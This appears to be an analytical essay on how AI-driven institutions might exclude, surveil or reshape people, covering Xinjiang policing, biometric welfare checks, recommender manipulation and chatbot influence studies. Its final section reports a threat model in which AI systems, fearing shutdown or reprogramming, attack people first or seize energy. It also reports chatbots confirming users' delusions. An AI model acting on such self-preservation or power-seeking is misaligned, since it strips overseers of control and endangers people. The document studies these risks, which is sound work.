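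Scott calls this "legibility", which here means how well a person fits the categories and measurements an institution or machine uses to handle people. Legibility also has benefits, since a government needs lists of people to vaccinate children or pay pensions. The harms tend to fall on people who do not fit the categories. For example, a form that requires a fixed address may completely stop a homeless applicant, though it causes most applicants no difficulty.

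Being illegible to an automated system is different from being opaque. An elderly farmer's fingertips may be too worn for a scanner to read, even though his whole village knows where he will be at noon. A spy with perfect papers is legible to the system but opaque, because his intentions are hidden.

### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

India's largest welfare programme sells subsidised food through local shops. Some dealers sell part of the grain elsewhere and record it as sold to customers who never received it. To prevent this, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint check against the national identity database at each sale. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the change in areas with about 15 million beneficiaries, randomly assigning sub-districts either to start using the checks or to wait.

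The fingerprint check did not reduce corruption by itself, because a dealer could still give a customer less than the recorded amount. It made little difference to the amount of food the average household received. But households that had not already linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10 per cent of their benefits, even though they were as entitled to food as anybody else.

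The state later began using the recorded sales to decide how much grain to send each shop. Suppose a shop receives 100 sacks a month and records 80 as sold, while the dealer secretly sells the other 20. After five months, the records show 100 sacks in stock. If the state assumes the sacks are there, it sends nothing in the sixth month. The shop then has no grain, and its customers go hungry because of the dealer's fraud.

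Corruption fell after this change, which saved the state money, but Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The evidence for the later stage is somewhat weaker than for the first because it comes from a natural experiment, in which researchers did not assign the change at random.

The state government decided how strict to be and gained from the lower spending. The case is good evidence for the structural version of the argument because the government had no wish to exclude these families and nothing to fear from them. It could have been less strict, for instance by accepting another proof of identity or forgiving old gaps in the stock records. India's National Food Security Act lets people complain to a district officer, but a complaint that takes two months to settle does little for a family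 that needs rice this week.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities detained many of them, up to a million by some estimates, in camps for "political education". One of the main tools in this campaign was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data about everyone in the region and flags people for officials to investigate. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained the app officials used to communicate with the platform and had security specialists reverse-engineer it.

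The platform sent officials to investigate people for reasons such as these:

- They used more electricity than normal.
- They drove a car or used a phone registered to someone else.
- The platform had lost track of their phone, car or identity card.
- They had left the area where they were registered to live.
- They had stayed abroad "for too long".
- One of their relatives had obtained a new phone number.

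The authorities also considered it suspicious to avoid the front door, to keep away from the neighbours, or to use any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Many of the listed behaviours were not crimes under Chinese law.

Much of the platform seems to have relied on simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the system prompted an official to find out why. The official picked an explanation from a menu and noted whether the police should look further. For electricity use, the menu included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". A person with an unusual but innocent reason could easily be recorded under "no explanation".

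The consequences varied with how threatening a person seemed. Some people went to prisons or camps, and others could not leave their home district, enter public places or travel abroad. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after his release from police detention, then set off an alarm on entering a shopping mall. The police told him to keep away from public places and said they updated the list every day. After another alarm at a checkpoint, he spent weeks at home, although nobody had locked him in.

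Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged. One woman's entry records four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Others had repeatedly switched off their phones, had no fixed address, or were born after the 1980s, a generation that officials distrusted. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 per cent of cases, but did not allege that any of these detainees had committed or planned violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative.

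According to one man's entry, suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". Officials held him because they couldn't establish that he was harmless, which is close to the opacity argument. Unlike a company choosing a business partner, a police force can detain someone until it is satisfied that he is harmless.

The case does not show, however, that being unusual was enough. The platform monitored everyone in Xinjiang, and most of its rules did not mention religion or ethnicity, yet Human Rights Watch is confident that everybody on the Aksu list was Uyghur. Many entries also concern ordinary Muslim practice, such as studying the Quran or wearing a veil. Maya Wang, who led the research, calls this kind of predictive policing "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repression. If she is right, the government had already decided whom to distrust, and the flags mainly helped it choose among them and give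 reasons. The list also omits people whom the platform flagged but officials cleared, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Officials made the results worse in some ways and better in others. One told Human Rights Watch that each area had a quota of arrests, so they began to detain people at random, including drunks, people who argued with neighbours and people who seemed lazy. Later, tired and resentful, the same officials would ask a flagged villager whether he had just been working in his fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that all was well. Full automation would remove small human refusals like this one. The police had less freedom than this suggests, because superiors ordered officers to follow the platform unquestioningly, though early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk, according to Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) in *The party's AI*, a report for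 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

The regional authorities therefore controlled the threshold through both the rules and the quotas. They gained closer control over the population, and the state-owned military contractor that built the platform gained a product. The contractor later built another platform in the Ningxia region under a contract worth nearly $43 million. The people affected had no formal way to find out what the platform held about them or to obtain redress. China's constitution requires prosecutors or a court to approve every arrest, but neither appears to have taken part in these detentions.

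### A hundred false alarms for each correct one

Even an honest government with a much better detector would have a problem if it were searching for something rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is planning an attack, and a detector is right about 99 per cent of the attackers (its sensitivity) and 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). In a city of 1 million people, the results would be:

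| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

The detector flags about 100 harmless people for each attacker it finds, so a person it flags has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of being an attacker. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy. This happens because the harmless group is so large that 1 per cent of it outnumbers all the attackers.

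A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Running another test with the same accuracy on the 10,098 people flagged would leave about 98 attackers and 100 harmless people still flagged. But if the second check is done by an officer reading the same records, or by a model with the same training, it will tend to repeat the first test's mistakes and clear hardly anyone.

Whether a calculating system acts on such poor evidence depends partly on how hard the restriction is to impose. In the earlier calculation, suppression was worthwhile for the system if *qL* was greater than *c* + *rK*. With *q* at about 0.01 and *L* at 100, the expected loss from leaving a flagged person alone is 1, far less than the 7 it took to suppress someone. The system would act only if one attacker could cause it a loss of more than about 700. But if barring someone from a shopping mall takes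 0.5 and provokes no backlash, barring all 10,098 flagged people is worthwhile. A detector's inaccuracy therefore protects people less from restrictions that are easy to impose, like Alim's, than from ones that are hard to impose, like prison. The calculation leaves out how much a restriction hurts a harmless person, unless the system cares about that person or someone penalizes it for the harm.

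### Surveillance since 2025

The evidence on the Xinjiang platform dates from 2016 to 2020, before language models were in wide use. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party has since come to rely more on AI for internal security. It describes AI as a way to work around a fragmented security bureaucracy without restructuring it, but one that may create new weaknesses.

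Some of the old categories seem to have survived. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, searched 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that the terms in use included "Untrustworthy Persons" and "Persons Who Went Abroad and Did Not Return", along with a scheme of 11 types and 59 kinds of people to watch. These records are good evidence of what officials wanted to buy, but weaker evidence of how well it worked or whom they used it on.

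Patents show what designers now have in mind. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes one from a university in Chongqing aimed at petitioners, people who ask the authorities to correct a wrong, often for years. Cameras and noise sensors in the offices where they meet officials would warn police of heightened emotion. The system would also class a petitioner as high risk for any of several reasons, among them:

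- posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month
- having had no steady work for over a year
- being homeless
- not leaving home for seven days or more

An official could reasonably consider the first disruptive. The last would flag recluses, but also people with flu. Another patent, from Guizhou, proposed using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports of a person's personality traits and "long-term emotional states". It treats serious mental illness and tense family relationships as signs of danger, and China Media Project points out that it's unclear how the system would allow for someone whose family is tense because a parent is abusive. Nobody knows how many of these inventions the police will use.

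Foreign companies' models can be used without the companies' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that was misusing Claude, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

Democracies also use such tools. During a large immigration operation in Minnesota in 2026, US agents had a phone app called Mobile Fortify that scans a person's face and searches several government databases. In an opinion piece, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that the app turned immigration enforcement into a wider dragnet that could reach citizens too. A lawsuit in Maine bears more directly on disruptive people, because it concerns people who had been observing immigration agents. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can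 feed border screening, analytics*, reports that court records from the case show how the immigration agency's data about a person can feed into screening at the border. Observing agents could therefore lead to extra checks at an airport, but this doesn't prove that officials used such checks as punishment. Unlike anyone on the Aksu list, the observers could take the matter to court.

### Judging minds from faces and voices

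Other systems are meant to detect a person's state of mind. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, the company Tiandy showed a camera that measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people at once after they stand in front of it for about ten seconds. It highlights abnormal readings in yellow or red. Tiandy claims the results are more than 90 per cent accurate, and exhibitors presented such equipment as a way to assess a suspect's mental state and risk level, according to *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026).

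That figure concerns vital signs. A camera could measure a racing heart perfectly without showing whether the person was guilty, frightened of the police or ill. The same camera can also have humane uses. Tiandy says it can warn of a medical emergency and report officers who leave a detainee unattended.

At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial-recognition roll call flagged some prisoners as angry, and a psychologist then intervened. One company sells software that scores prisoners on their "degree of viciousness". Ryan and colleagues worry that such systems could punish people for their feelings regardless of what they do. People whose faces do not express feelings in the usual way could fare even worse. Many autistic people make little eye contact, for example, so a system that treated this as a sign of evasiveness would repeatedly misjudge them.

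Speech recognition provides firmer evidence of unequal errors. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The program invented words or whole sentences in 1.7 per cent of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of the others, apparently because it tended to fill long pauses. If errors were independent, a 50-segment interview would have a 58 per cent chance of containing at least one invented passage for a speaker with aphasia, and a 45 per cent chance for another speaker. Whisper has since had much more capable successors, so these rates are probably out of date. Unequal errors may persist, however, because developers usually have far fewer recordings of unusual speech to train on.

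Employers use speech recognition in automated video interviews. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf woman who was turned down for promotion at the software company Intuit after such an interview. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning but did not get it, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". Intuit and HireVue, which supplied the interview software, denied the allegations. In a case like this the employer and its supplier set the standard, and the employer saves the cost of interviewers. An applicant may not know that she was rejected because of a transcription error rather than a weak answer.

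The law offers such applicants some protection. American employers must make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, and may not use a selection test that screens them out unless it is job-related and necessary for the business. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban does not cover police stations and prisons. The Act also forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, which would rule out a system like the one in the Guizhou patent if it used nothing else. A police force could avoid this second ban by adding objective facts linked to a crime.

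### What an appeal changes

Appeals can correct individual mistakes and also affect how many mistakes an institution is willing to make. Suppose all 10,098 people flagged in the imaginary city could demand a one-hour hearing. The police would spend about 102 hours on hearings for each attacker they found, which would give them a strong reason to flag fewer people. Without hearings, flagging someone would create almost no extra work for them.

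People can appeal only if they know that a system has flagged them. ELITE, a Palantir app, helps US immigration agents find people to target. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires for the app. That makes it harder for people to learn what data the app uses about them, let alone correct it.

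People flagged by an automated system also need to know the reasons for its assessment. Shanghai's prosecutors use a program called the 206 System to help assess how dangerous suspects are and decide whether to arrest them. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation, but did not fully disclose the data, the method or the accuracy figures. A defence lawyer who does not know that the program considers occupation cannot show that it got a client's occupation wrong.

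Whoever hears the appeal must be free to disagree with the machine. A related system in Shanghai recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior, according to Ryan and colleagues. Requiring reasons is sensible in principle because it could expose favouritism, but a prosecutor with many files will usually agree with the system if disagreeing takes much longer.

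European data protection law partly addresses this problem by generally prohibiting fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand a human review. This helps only if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion, and in an AI-dominated world, the system that flagged people might also judge their appeals. In the imaginary city, a second check reduced the false alarms from about 10,000 to 100 because its errors were independent of the first check's. An appeal to another copy of the same model, using the same data, could leave nearly all of the 10,000 false alarms uncorrected.

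## Making people more predictable

An institution that keeps misjudging people can try to predict them better, but it could also gain by changing them until they fit its predictions. If it changes people instead of excluding them, it keeps the value of their work. It may also meet less resistance, because their friends see no refusal or arrest to protest.

### Clicks now and clicks later

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. Companies train many of these systems to get as many clicks as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a better way to do this than learning what people like and showing them more of it is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in Shmueli and Tafti, 2020, *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*). In Russell's example, people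 with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so a system could gain by making moderate users more extreme. It could do this without understanding politics, just by finding through trial and error that certain sequences of posts led to more clicks later.

Suppose a system shows a user 100 videos a month for two months. She wants gardening videos on some days and chess videos on others, but the system can't tell which she wants, so she clicks on half of those it shows her. At first she clicks on only 40 per cent of videos about political scandals, but after a month of them she loses interest in everything else and clicks on 80 per cent.

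| What the system shows | Clicks in month 1 | Clicks in month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening and chess in both months | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Scandals in both months | 40 | 80 | 120 |

A system that counts clicks over both months does better by showing scandals, because it loses 10 clicks in the first month but gains 30 in the second. A system that optimises only the next click has no incentive to change her taste, because gardening and chess always have the better chance of a click in the first month. It could still change her taste by accident. If she had started out clicking on 55 per cent of the scandal videos, the system would have shown them from the first day, and her taste would have narrowed in the same way.

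The longer plan gets more clicks only if enough users' tastes shift. If only a fifth of users develop the new taste and the system goes back to gardening and chess for the rest, the second month averages 56 clicks and the total is 96, which is less than the system would have got by leaving everyone's tastes alone. The two plans get the same total when a third of users change.

### Simulated users

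Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near either of two other directions, which made them easier for a system to satisfy. Tastes drifted towards whatever users expected to find satisfying, given what the system had been showing them.

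A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement made users' tastes converge on a single point. One trained only on the next choice had the same effect, but weaker, as the example of accidental narrowing would suggest.

The researchers then scored the items users had chosen in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random. They treated the random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. To discourage manipulation, they also trained a long-run recommender on all three scores, which penalised it for moving users' tastes far from their original ones or from those they would have developed with the random feed.

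| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-run system had the highest engagement, but what it had led users to choose was worth nothing by their original tastes. The penalty fixed most of this problem but lowered engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company funded by advertising would be reluctant to accept. A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. A penalised system trained with that model did nearly as well.

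The experiment shows that the incentive can exist, but not how common it is. The researchers chose a set-up in which manipulation would be rewarded, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders had.

### Making predictions come true

A company that sells predictions has a different reason to change people's behavior, which is to make its predictions look accurate. Shmueli and Tafti imagine a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how risky its drivers are, measured by how much they use the app while driving. To demonstrate its accuracy, the platform gives the insurer forecasts of next week's use for a sample of drivers. During the week, it makes these forecasts look excellent by sending extra notifications to drivers whose use is below the forecast and fewer to those whose use is above it.

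Shmueli and Tafti show that the expected squared error of such a forecast is

noise + (effect + bias)² + variance

The noise is variation in behaviour that no model could predict, and the variance comes from limited training data. The effect is how much the notifications change a driver's average behaviour, and the bias is how far that average would have been above the forecast without them. If a driver would have used the app for 20 minutes and the forecast is 30, the bias is −10, which adds (−10)² = 100 to the error. Notifications that add 8 minutes of use cut this to (8 − 10)² = 4. This reduces the error without the model learning anything new about the driver, and the extra app use puts the driver in more danger.

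The insurer also loses if it buys forecasts for other drivers and the platform does not modify their behaviour, because those forecasts will be as poor as before. Shmueli and Tafti add that behaviour modification can make people more alike as well as more predictable.

They present no evidence that any platform has done this. But when an institution judges people by predicting their behavior, its predictions may be accurate partly because of what it did to them. A scoring program could have the same effect without anyone planning it. If a low score forces a borrower to take a more expensive loan, the score makes default more likely.

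### Learning a taste or changing it

The main objection to Russell's claim is that changing people is difficult. Showing users what they already like gets clicks immediately, while any gain from shifting their tastes may be too small and slow for a system to detect among the random variation in their behaviour. Engagement would also rise if the system had only become better at learning what people liked, so a rise doesn't show that their tastes have changed. If the user in the example clicks on more chess videos after a year, the system may have made her more interested in chess, or it may just have learned that she prefers videos about endgames.

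A field experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate learning about people from influencing them. A platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content. Its recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this mainly to the recommender's learning, and suggests that companies could use such campaigns to uncover tastes that users already have. But the campaign prompted the behaviour that the recommender learned from, so a passing interest could have become a lasting part of someone's feed.

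The best evidence that a feed can change people's attitudes comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more engaged. Their views on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of a group to a position more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

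Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. This may be why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no change in political attitudes.

These results support part of Russell's claim. The feed changed what people thought, and some of the change outlasted it. But Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty or hostility between the parties, where one would expect to see moderates becoming extreme. They did not test whether users became easier to predict, or whether users' changed views led to more clicks for the algorithm.

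### Writing and ideas that become more alike

Language models could make people more alike even if nobody has an incentive to make them so, because so many people consult the same few models. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total. People who had help from AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people without it, but their ideas as a group were 0.86 standard deviations less varied. The second effect is large but based on only six estimates. A likely reason for it is that the models' own suggestions vary little. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 with people's ideas in five datasets, and the models' ideas were more similar to one another in all five.

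Each person may therefore be better off using AI while the group loses variety, and users may not notice the loss. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's ideas converged even though each of them felt more productive.

The effect can extend to what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. Essays by people who had the chatbot write much of the text were nearly 70 per cent more likely to stay neutral. However, these people chose to rely on it heavily, and might have had weaker opinions to begin with.

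A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models. The students had made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays the same way, towards a kind of text that no student had written. This happened even when the researchers asked the models only to correct grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a Claude Haiku model, while correcting the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

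The models in these studies were small or are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. It is also unclear whether uniform writing makes the people who send it more predictable. An institution could predict a chatbot user's next letter quite well but learn less from it about the sender. Someone who uses a chatbot to appeal to automated buyers might likewise produce text that those systems can process more easily while revealing less about themselves.

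### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied influence on individuals in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause such distortion. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and its ratings were usually close to those of human checkers. Anthropic gives these rates for the most severe category:

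| What the conversation could distort | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude for moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

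Some users appeared to act on what Claude told them. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted. Several regretted it at once, and one commented, "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report regrets.

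This differs somewhat from what Russell described, because Claude was mostly agreeing with users who had asked it to, and did not steer them towards tastes that suited it. A chatbot that helps convince one person that spies are following them and another that they are a prophet makes both of them more unusual, and probably harder for an institution to predict.

The incentive may be similar, though. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to conversations in general. Their approval was below average when they had come to regret an action, but stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. A company that trained a model to win immediate approval could therefore reward it for misleading people. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged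 nor discouraged disempowering replies. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could be because different people were sending feedback.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot could also push people in a direction its owner has chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, one of these groups had a single conversation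 in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion and by 21 points after the open conversation. The margin of error on the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect of covert persuasion on that question could be zero.

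One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never saw its arguments, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But even among people who did see them, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

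This is good evidence that a company could not quietly change its users' political views by changing a chatbot's instructions. The evidence is limited because Velez and colleagues tested only one issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot, and measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it had time to fade. In an earlier test on the same site, people paid by the researchers to discuss social media with a favourably biased chatbot shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

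Another reason the covert effect was weak is that people were free to talk about something else. In an AI-dominated world, an automated benefits office could require claimants to discuss its rules with a chatbot before it paid them. That would be closer to the open conversation, except that claimants could not leave without losing their payments.

### When influence becomes a loss of autonomy

People often change one another's minds, and some of the largest changes are welcome. An effect size therefore cannot show whether anyone has lost the ability to form their own aims and act on them.

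A good teacher may change a pupil more than any feed could. Someone who starts music classes liking only pop songs might leave wanting to play the cello for life. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would be high for this teacher, because the pupil's new taste is far from both the old one and any taste a random playlist would have produced. But the teacher gives reasons, the pupil can question them or leave, and the lessons make the pupil better at judging music independently. A teacher who marked pupils down whenever they disagreed would damage their autonomy more, even if their tastes changed less.

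An addictive feed can reduce autonomy without changing anyone's tastes. A user who wants to be asleep by eleven but scrolls until one still has her own aim but fails to act on it. If she is glad she spent the evening that way, it is harder to say she has lost anything. Her approval counts for less if the feed produced it, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and rated the conversations highly. It would help to know whether she would still approve after learning how her taste had changed, and what she would have thought of the change beforehand. Her earlier disapproval should not settle the question, though, because the music teacher would then fail the same test.

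An assistant that writes all of a person's messages is a harder case, because its effect on their autonomy depends on how they use it. The translator might tell it what she wants to say to a client, then read and correct the draft, as a manager does with a secretary. She could become worse at composing letters without losing much autonomy. Sharma and colleagues compare this to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They think losing a skill this way matters only if the skill was part of seeing the world accurately, judging what is important or acting on that judgement.

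If she only presses send, the assistant is deciding whether she forgives her sister or accepts a lower fee. She might not notice if it always chose the more agreeable answer, and her clients and relatives would get to know the assistant instead of her. Whoever ran it could predict her messages almost perfectly and alter what she and millions of other people said by editing one instruction, as Velez and colleagues did with their chatbot. The people in that experiment could at least read what the chatbot wrote about basic income and disagree with it, but she would have to start reading her messages to do the same.

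## Reasons an AI-dominated world might leave people free

AI systems that could exclude, suppress or reshape people might still have reasons to leave them alone. According to Premise 4, none of these reasons is strong enough. People might be worth trading with, or AI systems might need laws that also protected people. Sparing people might use almost none of a very rich civilisation's resources. Developers might train models to respect human freedom, and rival systems might restrain one another. Any of these could protect a quiet, predictable majority but not people who are disruptive or opaque. Any of them could also prevent mistreatment without ending domination, if the systems kept the power to interfere but chose not to use it.

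### Work that AI systems might pay for

People could still have something to sell to an AI system that did every job better than they did, because of comparative advantage, which economists normally use to explain trade between countries. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge 300 dollars. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth 500 dollars, so she gains 200 dollars by hiring Betty, even though Alice is faster.

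An AI system can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to look after its servers, because steering repair robots would take computing power away from finding primes. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy, and a system short of energy would do better to repair the servers itself and seize the power stations.

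Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable system may gain more from hiring people, because its own computing becomes more valuable. But this holds only if the system improves more at its preferred work than at the work people do. Suppose the translator needs an hour for a page and an AI system needs one minute of computing, and that the system can earn 10,000 dollars an hour by using its computing for other work. It would lose about 167 dollars in earnings by translating the page, so it could pay her up to that amount. If a better model needs only one second and its computing is still worth 10,000 dollars an hour, the most it would pay is about 2.80 dollars. She still has a comparative advantage and both sides still gain from the deal, but she can't live on 2.80 dollars an hour.

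### Wages, land and energy

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard economic model to show how wages could fall this far. The economy's output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

where *L* is labour (including AI), *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Suppose *c* is 0.1, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while the amount of land stays the same. Wages then change by a factor of 1,000^−0.1, which cuts them in half. Better technology could offset the fall for many years, but Epoch AI expects progress to slow as it approaches physical limits. It puts the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2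 in 3 within 100.

*Wages under superintelligence* reaches a similar result with a different argument. If AI systems use every machine more productively than people do, they can outbid people for machines, and workers can earn only what their labour is worth without them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more optimistic, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AI and could specialise, but it acknowledges that nothing guarantees high wages. Epoch AI points out that people could also live on dividends or state payments.

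Comparative advantage also gives people no control over the land they live on. If a data centre operator could pay ten times as much for the site of the translator's flat, her landlord would have a reason to sell, no matter how much translation work she still had.

Trade partly protects opaque people in jobs where they can do little harm, though they may have to accept lower pay. It protects disruptive people less, because an employer would weigh a union organiser's work against the strikes she might call. It also does not prevent domination where one AI system is the only buyer, since that system could take away a person's living at any time.

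### Rights for AI systems

Even if both sides gain from trade, either might gain more by taking everything the other has. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law encourages this. AI systems are property, so a company may switch off or reprogram one whose goals differ from its own, and the system therefore has a reason to strike first. In their model, people and AI systems face these payoffs, with people's listed first:

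| | AI systems attack | AI systems hold back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People hold back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is equivalent to defecting. A treaty would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Giving AI systems a simple right not to be switched off would not help either, because people might withdraw it as the systems grew more powerful.

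Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This calculation gives future bargains the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but with a high enough discount no number would be enough. If each bargain is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. With billions of small contracts, the discount on each could be tiny. The problem is more serious for an AI system that expects its owner to replace it next month.

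Trust matters too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Suppose lasting peace is worth 6,000 to each side, and *p* is the probability that the other side will hold back. Holding back is better if

6,000*p* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 1/2. If peace is worth 10,000, *p* needs to be above only 1/6. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems, because a concession that costs something is a more believable sign of peaceful intentions.

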